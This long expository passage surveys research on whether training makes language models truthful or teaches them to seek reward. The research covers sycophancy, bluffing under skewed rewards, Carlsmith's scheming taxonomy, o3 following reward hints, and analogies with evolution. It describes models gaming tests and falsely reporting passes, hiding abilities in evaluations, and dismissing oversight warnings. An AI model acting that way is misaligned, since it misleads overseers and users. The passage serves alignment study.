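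In *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the idea into a general account of assistants. A base model learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, you ask what sort of person would give that answer. A helpful and knowledgeable person would say "Canberra", and a few bad marks are weak evidence that the Assistant is somebody else. They argue that reusing a character from pretraining is a simple way to fit the later training, so a model is more likely to do this than to build new goals. They also cite evidence that researchers can make the Assistant sycophantic by artificially activating the internal features that are active when a model reads sycophantic human writing.

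On this account, a small amount of bad training can do wide damage. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code became hostile in unrelated conversations. They explain that writing such code without being asked is evidence of a malicious character. The models did not become hostile in this way when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

They give a similar example about honesty. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential. The developer can reward it for claiming not to know the instructions, or for replying that it can't share them. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, and they expect that rewarding it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. If this is right, the harm from a wrong grade depends on who would plausibly give the rewarded answer. An honest person could say "Sydney"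 by mistake, so rewarding that answer should do less general damage than rewarding one that only a liar would give.

It is uncertain how well this holds up under stronger optimisation. Marks and colleagues expect that larger-scale training after the prediction stage will give models more opportunity to learn goals that don't belong to any character. However, their intuition is that their account was no less useful during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up this training. They also describe a model trained for user engagement that learns to select whichever character each user finds most engaging. Each reply would still sound like a person, but a user who enjoys agreement would presumably get an agreeable character.

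### Where the true answer also scores

On most questions that a grader can check, the true answer gets the reward, so training should make models more accurate. Experiments support this, although the details of the reward make a large difference. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting ignorance and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the averages over four sets of factual questions, without access to search results:

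| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The right-or-wrong reward taught the model to give more true answers, but it also eliminated "I don't know", so the model gave more false answers too. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half with almost no loss of correct ones. When search results were available, this reward increased correct answers and reduced wrong ones on all four question sets. On one of them, correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6% and wrong ones fell from 43.5% to 19.4%.

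Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, rewarded a model for longer answers only if a second model found no contradiction between the whole answer and documents from the web. This lowered the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. When they made the model guess on short questions, it was about as accurate as before. This suggests that it had become better at leaving out claims it was likely to get wrong, rather than learning new facts or forgetting old ones, so it must already have had some usable information about which claims those were. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the knowledge, but the model had not been making full use of it before the reward changed.

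The same experiments included a reward that depended only weakly on factual accuracy. A language model rated each answer's overall quality from 0 to 10, and in one example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1. After training on these ratings, the rate of false claims in long answers rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.4%, and the rate of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 58.4%. This is roughly what you would expect if a model's habits survive training on such a reward.

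However, Chen and colleagues did not optimise very strongly. They stopped training if the model lost more than 10% on any test of general ability. When they allowed stronger optimisation in their own factual method, by weakening the penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model learned to give short, uninformative answers that contained little to contradict, even though the reward was designed for truth.

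Checking only the final answer also leaves false reasoning unpunished. *KnowRL* (2025) and *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) therefore propose additional rewards for factually supported reasoning steps. All of these methods need a source that can establish the facts, so they can't show what happens where graders can't check them.

### When the grader cannot check

The remaining argument is that telling the truth is one habit that works almost everywhere. A model that tailors its answers must identify the grader, infer what that grader believes and detect when this differs from the truth, which is a lot of extra work for a small gain in reward. But this may be easier for a language model than the argument suggests, because pretraining already teaches it to predict what different people believe and say.

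Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested how well honest habits hold up on tasks of this kind. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python function and either calls it correct or calls it buggy and gives an input on which it fails. A program can confirm a failing input, but passing tests can't prove that a function is correct. The reward therefore pays $b$ whenever the model says "correct" and $r$ when it supplies a working counterexample. If the function is buggy, calling it correct is a bluff that always earns $b$. An honest attempt earns $r$ with probability $p$, the rate at which the model's counterexamples work, so honesty pays better on average when

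$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of their coding models had $p = 0.735$. With $r = 1$, it did better by bluffing whenever $b$ was above 0.735.

They varied the rewards in seven set-ups, which covered logic puzzles, two coding models and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the unchecked answer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant cases. When the ratio was well below 1, honesty generally collapsed. One logic model gave the honest verdict 99% of the time before this training, but at a ratio of 0.80 it ended at 3% or less. Its strong habit of honesty gave it little protection once bluffing earned more reward. Even if a model bluffs in only one of 100 answers, about 8% of groups of eight answers contain a bluff that training can reinforce.

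The collapsed versions of that logic model still represented the right answer but had stopped reporting it. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations before the training, then applied it to the collapsed versions. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time.

Just below the threshold, a model could recover by getting better at the honest task. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs of the logic model became less honest and then returned to 68–85% honesty, because practice raised $p$ from 0.77 to about 0.86. In a control condition, honest answers were rewarded at random, with a probability equal to the untrained model's success rate. Getting better therefore no longer increased the reward, and every control run below the threshold collapsed.

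In another experiment on harder puzzles, a model was first rewarded only for answers with valid proofs and then trained on a reward with a ratio of 0.92. It stayed at least 67% honest, whereas the same model trained on the second reward from the start fell to 4–15%. The first phase had raised $p$ from 0.66 to 0.77, which was enough for honesty to earn more reward than bluffing again, so the result is not clear evidence that an honest habit survived a bad signal.

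These experiments also show how training on one question affects the answers to others, which the covariance formula cannot describe. For correct functions, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it also made the models say "correct" about buggy ones. To a first approximation, an update makes a model more honest only when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1+\kappa$$

where $\kappa$ is the relative strength of this pull and $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards cases where the model still gives both verdicts. The pull fades as the model settles on an answer for the correct functions. A run slightly above the threshold can therefore become less honest before it recovers.

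When Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct functions from training, one coding model identified 92% of the buggy ones after ten steps, compared with 26% when training included correct functions. By step 30 it also called every correct function buggy, although it had recognised 80% of them before training. The model carried a preference for one verdict from question to question, rather than a habit of reporting the truth.

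This is strong evidence against assuming that truthfulness will be the habit that generalises. It is narrow, though, because the models had at most about four billion parameters and each trained on a single task. In ordinary training, no single word is the right answer to most questions, so reporting the truth may be the simplest habit that fits them. Truthfulness spread to new topics in Joshi and colleagues' experiment, which gives that possibility some support.

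### What the view predicts

The results show that some rewards can make an honest model dishonest. The view that truthful habits survive is more defensible when limited to cases where bad grades are a small part of varied training and reward falsehoods the model rarely produces. If this narrower view is right, those falsehoods should stay rare after training even though a grader would have rewarded them, and a few badly graded topics should do little harm to accuracy on the others.

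A developer could test this by reversing the grades on one recognisable kind of question, perhaps 2% of a varied training set, and grading everything else correctly. If the model learned to answer new questions of that kind falsely while staying accurate elsewhere, the correctly graded questions would not be giving the protection that the view expects. The result would be stronger evidence against the view if the model had almost never given those false answers before training, because a model should have little chance to be rewarded for answers it rarely tries.

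## The view that models learn to pursue the score itself

If a model learns to give false answers to questions whose grades are reversed, it may have learned a separate habit for those questions. Or it may have learned a general strategy of working out what its grader would reward and saying that. A model that had learned this strategy could adapt to a new grader without further training.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model, a version of OpenAI's o3 from late in one stage of its training, reasoned about the conflict and gave an even number. Højmark and colleagues picked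 this example by hand, so it shows that such reasoning occurs but not how often.

A high score alone is not evidence of reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a post that mathematically models how reward-seeking emerges, points out that in the extreme case a model could memorise a good action for every training task.

The argument about selection explains reward-seeking, and not just high scores, only if it applies to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Correctly predicting the grader's verdict earns reward even on questions the grader gets wrong, so over the course of training it is rewarded more reliably than telling the truth. But training can strengthen this prediction only if the model already reasons about its grader some of the time, and does so well enough to get more reward.

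### Four things a high-scoring model might want

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, classifies models that do well in training by what they are trying to achieve. He assumes that the models make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and "wanting" is shorthand for this. He distinguishes four kinds:

- *Training saints* want the thing that the training process rewards. If it rewards collecting gold coins, they want gold coins.
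- *Misgeneralised non-training-gamers* want something else that went along with high scores, and they ignore the score itself. Carlsmith imagines a model trained to help with science that learns to follow its curiosity, even where this conflicts with being harmless and honest.
- *Reward-on-the-episode seekers* want reward, or some other part of the grading process, for its own sake. An episode is the period over which training pushes the model to do well.
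- *Schemers* want reward because they expect that earning it will give them, or other AI systems, more power later.

A training saint, a model that pursues whatever its training rewards, does what its developers intended only if training rewards what they intended. If raters consistently prefer agreement to truth, the model will pursue agreement.

Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking covers the last two kinds, because a model of either kind would change its behaviour if its beliefs about the grader changed. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on episode or beyond episode* discusses one intermediate case, a model that seeks reward for every model with the same weights, which could give it a reason to accept a lower score now.

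Carlsmith puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, though he says he is "just pulling a number from my gut". The estimate is for a goal-directed model, somewhat above human level, that understands its situation and learns from human feedback on varied, long tasks. His main reason for concern is that many different long-term aims would give a model a reason to perform well in training, while few aims of the other kinds would lead to the same performance. He gives no comparable figure for models that want reward for its own sake.

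### When each kind tells the truth

Suppose the user again suggests that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and every model represents Canberra as the right answer. The developers intended the models to give true answers, but the second model has learned to pursue agreement with users.

| What the model wants | It expects an answer key | It expects a rater who likes agreement | It expects no grading |
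|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intended | "Canberra" | "Canberra" | "Canberra" |
| To agree with users | "Sydney" | "Sydney" | "Sydney" |
| Reward for its own sake | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | No clear prediction |
| Reward for a later aim | "Canberra" | "Sydney" | Whatever serves the aim |

If a model ignores the score, its truthfulness depends on which goal it has learned. A model that values reporting facts will say "Canberra" even to a rater who will mark it down. If the model values agreement instead, grading it against an answer key will not make it truthful until the training changes its goal. A model that ignores the score is fairly easy to recognise because, as Carlsmith notes, it will generally reveal its goal even when doing so lowers its reward.

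A model that wants reward tells the truth when it thinks truth is graded and the grader can recognise it. When the grader holds a false belief, the model will repeat it. The human simulator in the vault example does the same, although it doesn't have to want anything. A model that wants reward would also admit to its bad tendencies if it believed the admission would earn reward, and Carlsmith suggests using this to test for those tendencies.

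This model's behavior is hard to predict when it expects no grading, since it then has no approval to pursue. But it may keep expecting grades after training ends. Redwood Research's *Training-time schemers vs behavioral schemers* argues that when training selects for reasoning about reward, it may also select for a belief that training is still going on. The model could then remain truthful long after its last update.

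A schemer would answer most questions, including those about capital cities, the same way as a reward-on-the-episode seeker. Its falsehoods would mostly be about its own motives and abilities. Carlsmith expects that it might hide some of its abilities in an evaluation, or put security flaws into a company's code, and accept a lower score as a result. It might also keep quiet about its motives in a test that rewards honesty about them, if it expects to gain more by waiting. But it would have a lot to lose if caught, so it might be truthful nearly all the time.

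### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

The main reason to expect reward-seeking is that the same strategy works in every training environment. Suppose a developer trains a model in 1,000 environments, each a task with its own rules and grader. One grader checks the format of a reply, another runs hidden tests on code, and a third uses a rater's judgment. A model that relies on habits has to learn what each environment rewards, while a reward-seeker can try to work out what the grader will check in all of them. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to increase as companies do more reinforcement learning and as models learn more about how they are trained.

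Adding more training environments can remove other unwanted goals more easily than it can remove reward-seeking. If a model acts on curiosity, developers can create tasks in which curiosity lowers the score, and the updates will weaken that goal. Such tasks don't work against a competent reward-seeker, because it will predict that curiosity scores badly and avoid it. It can score as high as a model with the goals the developers intended.

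*Physics of RL* turns the argument about varied training into a small mathematical model. In each environment, an attempt either includes reasoning about the grader or doesn't. Let $p$ be the probability that it does, $r$ the average reward when it does and $l$ the average reward when the model relies on ordinary skill at the task. The expected reward is

$$J = p\,r + (1-p)\,l$$

If training follows the gradient of $J$, the log-odds of reward-seeking change at a rate proportional to

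$$p(1-p)(r-l)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ also appeared in the formula for sycophancy, and it has the same effect here. If $r$ exceeds $l$ by 0.3, the rate is 0.075 when $p$ is one half but only about 0.0003 when $p$ is one in a thousand. Both $r$ and $l$ improve with practice, and when $p$ is one in a thousand, nearly all the practice goes to ordinary skill. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore wins either by starting with a higher average reward and keeping its lead because ordinary skill improves slowly, or by starting with an equal average reward and improving much faster.

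Adding training environments makes reward-seeking grow faster if it transfers between them. Suppose that when training strengthens reasoning about the grader in one environment, it also strengthens it a tenth as much in every other. With 101 similar environments, each gets the full effect of its own training plus a tenth of the effect from each of the other 100, so reward-seeking grows 11 times as fast as it would with one environment. If ordinary skills don't transfer, they improve no faster than they would with one environment.

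A simplified calculation gives a rough idea of how many environments it takes. Let $K$ be the factor by which transfer speeds up the growth of reward-seeking, and let $p_0$ be the probability of reward-seeking at the start. Let $A$ be the advantage $r-l$ added up over the time before ordinary skill catches up, with the learning rate set to 1. While $p$ is small, it grows at a rate of about $Kp^2(r-l)$. Solving this equation shows that reward-seeking takes off in time only if

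$$K A\, p_0 > 1$$

If $r$ stays fixed, reward-seeking that starts out ten times rarer needs roughly ten times as many environments. *Physics of RL* lets $r$ improve in its simulations and still finds a similar pattern, with the number of environments needed forming a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting probability on log-log axes. The pattern also appears with up to 10,000 environments that differ in difficulty and similarity. The absolute numbers mean little, because the post rescales the distances between environments to keep the simulations manageable.

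The post's model assumes that a perfect score is possible with or without reasoning about the grader. It also assumes that ordinary skill at a task doesn't help an AI that reasons about its grader on that task. The post describes this second assumption as probably pretty unrealistic. If ordinary skill did help, reward-seeking would be easier to reach in this model. But a commenter objects that if reward-seeking depends on ordinary skill in every environment, it may not be worth learning. The post proposes experiments to test the assumptions and cautions against taking the details too seriously.

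The model also suggests that reward-seeking is more likely to start on tasks where guessing what the grader checks makes a big difference, such as programming with hidden tests. If graders mark 98% of factual questions correctly, a perfect reward-seeker gains only 0.02 over a language model that always tells the truth, so the push toward reward-seeking is one fifteenth as strong as with a gap of 0.3. Reward-seeking would be slow to develop on factual questions by itself, but it could spread to them from other tasks.

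### When both motives earn the same score

If the grader makes no mistakes, an honest model and a reward-seeker can earn exactly the same reward, and the gap $r-l$ is zero. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by a group of alignment researchers, examines this case. A model starts with a mixture of motives, and each update changes a motive's weight in proportion to

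$$p_i(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is its current probability, $r_i$ the average reward it earns and $\bar r$ the average over all motives. If two motives earn equally high rewards, the more common one gets the larger push, which makes it more common still.

Suppose the model answers from an honest motive 2% of the time and from a desire for reward 1% of the time. Both kinds of attempt are always rewarded, and the other 97% fail. According to the equations, by the time the model succeeds 99% of the time, the honest motive accounts for 97% of attempts and the desire for reward about 2%, so the initial ratio of 2 to 1 has grown to about 50 to 1. If the starting proportions were reversed, the desire for reward would dominate instead, and the scores during training would be the same.

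This gives some support to the view that habits from pretraining survive, because those habits determine the starting mixture. The support weakens when the grader makes mistakes. Geodesic also considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and has a trick that always gets full marks. With a favourable start, the model can learn the faithful solution first, but in the idealised version, enough further training always ends with the trick. In simulations with a limited number of samples, luck in the first few steps can determine which of the two it uses for a long time. Geodesic presents these results as aids to intuition and doesn't claim they show what happens in language models.

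### Why narrower habits might win

A habit such as agreeing with the user can earn reward immediately, without any reasoning about a grader. A model that wants a high score also still has to learn how to get one. If it is graded against an answer key, for example, it has to know that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so reward-seeking saves it less learning than the argument about 1,000 environments suggests.

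The number of graders also affects how much a model gains from reasoning about them. If the same reward model scores every conversation, its preferences stay constant, and a fixed set of habits can earn as much reward as reasoning about the grader. Even if a developer uses an answer key for mathematics, unit tests for code and a reward model for conversation, the model may not need to think about graders, because the subject of the question already indicates which one will apply. A separate set of habits for each subject would be enough. Reasoning about the grader helps most when similar questions go to graders with different preferences and the prompt contains clues about which one it is. *Physics of RL* is consistent with this, since with few environments the model usually learns ordinary skill unless reward-seeking has a large advantage from the start.

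Schemers are also at a disadvantage because they have to reason from a long-term aim to the value of scoring well now, and look out for chances to act on that aim. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage that a schemer's goal can be very simple. Developers could increase the disadvantage by giving models less time to think or by making them reason in a form that people can read. A model that wants reward for its own sake avoids most of this reasoning, which is one reason to think it is more likely than a schemer.

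Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning increases reasoning about graders. OpenAI reports that o3 and later models reasoned more about grading and oversight as capabilities training went on, in alignment tests, capability tests and games. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, quotes OpenAI's statement that successful reward gaming remained very low over the same period. A model can think about its grader without acting on the thought, so it is unclear how much this reasoning affected the models' answers. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, have since found more direct evidence of reward-seeking by changing what versions of o3 believed about their grader.

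### Gaming a test by rote

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that neither reward gaming nor reward-seeking implies the other. In their example, a model always adds an instruction to skip the difficult tests when it writes code. If this once earned a high score, the training update could have made it a habit, and the model may never think about who checks the code or why. The models that called PyTorch components instead of writing their own kernels could have learned to do so in the same way.

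A reward-seeker may never game the grading. If it predicts that its grader will read the code carefully and penalise skipped tests, it will write code that works.

The difference matters for truthfulness because the two models respond differently to a better grader. Suppose both skip tests and then report that the program passes. Once developers penalise skipping tests, the model that did it by rote may have no other way to cheat, and its reports become true. The reward-seeker will look for something else the new grader misses. If it finds nothing, its reports also become true, but only for as long as it predicts that the grader would notice a false one. However, the rote habit can persist where nobody rewards it. A model might skip tests for a user who has no grader and only wants working software.

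Højmark and colleagues expect gaming and reward-seeking to occur together in some cases. A model that invents new tricks for unfamiliar tests has probably learned something about tests in general, so sophisticated gaming is better evidence of reward-seeking than one repeated trick is.

### A model that thinks its users want the false answer

A model that answers "Sydney" may be trying to please the user rather than the grader. Training has rewarded it for agreeing with people who sound unsure, and it may have inferred that such people want reassurance. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of step belief transfer. The model learns what the grader rewards and infers that users or developers want the same thing. This inference is reasonable because developers usually try to reward what they want.

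This model would still be dishonest in the sense defined earlier, since it represents Canberra as correct and says something else. But it should be easier to correct. If the user adds that he needs the right answer for an exam, a model trying to serve him has a reason to say "Canberra". A reward-seeker has that reason only if it predicts that the request changes what its grader will reward. In an ordinary conversation it might well predict this, and then both models would give the same reply.

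Models' written reasoning doesn't always show whether they are pursuing the score itself. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which a direct instruction conflicts with a hint about what will earn reward. Versions of o3 from later in training followed the hint more often than earlier ones. They did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that the model had to decode by reasoning alone, but not when the number was labeled "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". A later version sometimes followed the hint even when told emphatically that the developers did not want this.

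These results look like reward-seeking, but in the discussion below the post, one of the researchers reports that the model often persuaded itself that following the hint was intended. When the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, it sometimes decided that the warning was a bluff. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* likewise describes a model that kept finding ways to interpret a bad action as what its developers wanted. It may have sincerely misread their wishes or been looking for an excuse to do what had earned reward before. The same researcher thinks it is also impossible, for now, to tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or for some later aim.

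## How gradient training resembles natural selection, and how it differs

The covariance formula for RLHF has the same form as an equation biologists use to describe natural selection. Some writers also use the history of life to predict how training will affect AI systems. Some of their conclusions follow from the shared mathematics, but others depend on facts about biology that may not hold for training.

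### Price's equation

Take a population in which each individual has a trait with value $z$, such as the length of a bird's beak, and a fitness $w$, which is its number of offspring. Price's equation gives the change in the average trait from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\delta]}{\bar w}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average fitness, and $\delta$ is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its offspring. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when individuals with a high $z$ have more offspring. The second is the effect of offspring differing from their parents. Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, obtains both terms by subtracting the parents' average trait from the next generation's average, in which each parent counts in proportion to its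 fitness.

Suppose half the birds have 10 mm beaks and one chick each, and the other half have 12 mm beaks and three chicks each. The average fitness is 2 and the covariance between beak length and fitness is 1, so selection raises the average beak from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. If every chick's beak is 0.2 mm shorter than its parent's, the second term subtracts 0.2 mm.

We can apply the equation to RLHF by treating the possible answers to one prompt as the population, in the proportions that the base policy gives them, and setting $w = e^{\beta r}$. The average fitness is $Z$. Training changes an answer's probability but not its content, so $\delta$ is zero and the second term disappears. This leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(e^{\beta r}, z)/Z$, the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived.

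In the agreement example at $\beta = 1$, agreeing answers have a fitness of about 2.72 and corrections have a fitness of 1. With 20% of answers agreeing, the average fitness is about 1.34 and the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 1.72, or about 0.275. Dividing the covariance by the average fitness gives a rise of about 20 percentage points, from 20% to about 40%, which matches the earlier result.

Price's equation holds for any change in a population, whatever the cause, and *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls it tautological. If real training raised agreement only to 30%, you could keep $w = e^{\beta r}$ and enter the shortfall of about 10 points in the second term. That term would contain everything the ideal formula leaves out, including limited sampling and the effect of one question on another. The equation can't predict how large these effects are.

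### The replicator equation and policy gradients

The replicator equation follows a population continuously instead of from one generation to the next. Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, write it as

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of variant $i$, $f_i$ is its growth rate and $\bar f$ is the average growth rate. A variant spreads if it grows faster than average. Geodesic's equation for competing motives has the same form. If the growth rates stay fixed, the solution is

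$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{t f_i}}{Z_t}$$

with $Z_t$ making the shares add up to one. Replace $f$ with the reward $r$ and $t$ with $\beta$, and this is the ideal policy $\pi_\beta$. Stronger optimisation pressure therefore has the same effect as letting selection run for longer.

The replicator equation also describes a kind of gradient ascent. A policy gradient moves a model's weights in the direction that raises average reward fastest for a step of a given size. The size of the step is how much the weights change for an ordinary gradient, and how much the distribution over answers changes for a natural gradient. Otwinowski and LaMont explain that selection moves a population along the natural gradient of its average fitness. A natural policy gradient changes the probabilities of a model's answers in the same way, provided the model can adjust each probability freely.

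To see the difference, suppose a model has one adjustable number $\theta$, the log-odds that it agrees with the user, and that agreement earns 1 and correction earns 0. The average reward is then just $p$, the probability of agreement. The ordinary gradient changes $\theta$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. The natural gradient divides this by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution responds to $\theta$ and also equals $p(1-p)$ here. So $\theta$ rises at a constant rate of 1, and $p$ follows the replicator equation. With a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty, agreement reaches 50% after these times:

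| Agreement at the start | Natural gradient (replicator equation) | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 108 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 1,013 |

The natural gradient and the ordinary gradient favour the same answer, but if that answer's probability starts at 0.1% instead of 20%, training takes about 5 times as long with the natural gradient and about 155 times as long with the ordinary one. Comparing training to natural selection can therefore make a rare falsehood seem to spread much faster than it does. In Vanchurin's classification, Adam, a widely used training algorithm, falls between the two methods. A real model also has billions of weights instead of one, so these figures are only illustrative.

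### Lande's equation and traits that change together

Lande's equation describes how the averages of several traits change at once:

$$\frac{d\bar z_i}{dt} = \sum_j C_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \log W}{\partial \bar z_j}$$

$W$ is the fitness of an individual with average traits, and $C_{ij}$ is the covariance between traits $i$ and $j$ in the population. Vanchurin derives the equation from Price's by assuming that offspring resemble their parents on average and that fitness is approximately linear near the population's average. The covariance between fitness and a trait is then the slope of fitness times the variance of the trait, and dividing that slope by average fitness gives the slope of $\log W$.

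In the bird example, fitness rises by 1 for each millimetre of beak and is 2 at the average, so the slope of $\log W$ is 0.5. Multiplying this by the variance, which is 1, again gives an increase of 0.5 mm. The population climbs the gradient of log fitness, moving faster in directions where it varies more.

When traits vary together, selection on one also changes the other. Suppose answers vary in friendliness and in agreement with the user's mistakes, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.5. The grader's score rises by 0.2 per unit of friendliness and falls by 0.05 per unit of agreement, with the other trait held fixed. The change in agreement is 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05, or +0.05. Agreement with mistakes becomes more common, even though the grader penalizes it, because friendly answers tend to contain it. The effect lasts only while the two traits vary together. With enough friendly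 corrections to score, a grader can favour them over friendly agreement.

### Where training departs from evolution

The equations support the conclusion that training makes a false answer more common when the grader scores it above the true one. Training differs from evolution in several ways, and only some of the differences weaken this conclusion.

Evolution relies on random mutation, whereas training calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score. The difference is smaller than it seems, because Lande's equation shows that selection also follows a gradient on average. Grimmer proves that stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of training, faithfully simulates an asexual population once you add a particular form of random drift. The Adam optimizer also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries over part of earlier updates.

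Sampling answers in reinforcement learning works much like mutation, because the update can reinforce only what the model has tried. Once a variant appears, though, training is less likely than evolution to lose it by chance. Otwinowski and LaMont mention a standard model of evolution in which a variant with a 1% fitness advantage still dies out 99% of the time. In training, a false answer that scores higher than the rest of its group affects the weights the first time the model gives it. Calculating a gradient therefore does nothing to keep a model truthful when the grader is bad.

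Training also changes a single model, while evolution works on a population. The biologist Richard Lewontin's standard conditions for natural selection are that individuals differ, that they survive and reproduce at different rates, and that they pass these differences on. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that a system can adapt without a population or reproduction, as long as it varies, some of its states last longer than others, and each state keeps much of what came before.

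Arthur's example is a combination lock with 23 wheels of letters. At one random guess per second, finding a particular phrase would take about $10^{25}$ years. If each wheel stays in place once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes and uses only one lock throughout.

The lack of a population matters more for how answers affect one another. When a dishonest animal reproduces, its honest neighbour's genes stay the same. A language model's answers all come from one set of weights, so rewarding an answer on one topic can change its answers on others, as happened with Bottman and Oblomkov's buggy functions. This makes the result of training harder to predict, but not reliably better or worse.

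A more encouraging difference is that people choose the training signal and can revise it. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and a developer who finds that raters reward agreement can change the instructions or the raters. This weakens the conclusion for errors that somebody notices, but not for the errors that Cotra's argument is about, which developers share with their graders. Revision may even hide some problems, since a developer who adjusts the signal until no falsehoods are visible will be left with those that are hard to see.

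Feedback is also much denser in training. *The Standard Analogy* is a fictional dialogue in which the optimist Simplicia and the pessimist Doomimir argue about evolution and AI. Simplicia points out that the only feedback in natural selection is how many copies of genes get made, while developers can specify billions of inputs and the outputs they want. She argues that so much supervision leaves less room for surprising solutions.

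This describes pretraining well, since a passage of 1,000 tokens gives about 1,000 separate penalties. It describes automatic grading less well, since a solution of the same length may receive a single mark. Dense feedback also has to be correct. If labellers keep making the same mistake, more labels teach the model that mistake more precisely, as with the human simulator.

The last difference is that pretraining comes before reinforcement learning. Simplicia argues that if a model gets most of its abilities by copying the steps people take, a little reinforcement learning to steer it is much less dangerous than reinforcement learning that has to build those abilities. Doomimir replies that such a model only appears to work well, because training has optimised it to seem good to people.

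Pretraining sets the starting shares $p_i(0)$ in the replicator equation, so this difference weakens the conclusion much more for rare falsehoods than for common misconceptions.

### Getting something other than what you train for

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution to argue that developers will not get the AI systems they train for. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, they oppose the intuition that if you keep selecting AI systems that respond in a friendly way, you will end up with friendly ones.

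Their counterexample is that natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, but people mostly want things that used to go along with spreading genes, not the spreading itself. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, summarises two of the book's examples, the human taste for ice cream and the peacock's tail, both of which, according to the book, would have been hard to predict. Similarly, training a model on true answers might make it care about something that usually accompanies them, such as a satisfied user. The model would then tell the truth only as long as the two went together.

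In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people sometimes care about honesty for its own sake because of constraints on human evolution, so this may not show that training could produce the same result. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and has to build a whole brain, so it had no room for a complete guide to lying. Our ancestors also needed to look honest before they were clever enough to know when a lie was safe. Making them really care about honesty was a simple way to make them look honest.

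Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that it has much less need than natural selection for simple solutions such as a general concern for honesty. A model could instead learn to be honest in some situations and dishonest in others.

This is a good reason not to take comfort from human honesty, but a weaker reason to predict that models will be dishonest. It shows that a model can store many separate rules about when to lie, not that training will produce them. Training sometimes produces the general habit even when separate rules would fit the data, as in Joshi and colleagues' experiment.

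### Evolution and learning within a lifetime

Quintin Pope rejected the comparison with evolution two years before the book appeared, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023). He was mainly answering the claim that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of the methods that keep AI systems safe, but he makes the same objection to using evolution as evidence about goals.

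Pope argues that evolution works on two levels. Natural selection slowly changes the genes that build a brain, and the brain then learns from its own rewards and predictions. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the 20 years before evolution takes a single step. The brain's learning signals include pleasure and pain but not the spread of genes, so it is unsurprising that people don't end up wanting to spread their genes. Developers update a model's weights directly on the signal they have chosen, so training has no comparable gap between two levels.

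Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are the results of different training runs, because a person who grows up in a modern city learns there from the beginning. People today are therefore not like a model that behaved well in training and then badly in use. He thinks learning within a lifetime is a more informative comparison than evolution, though he adds that this is a very low bar.

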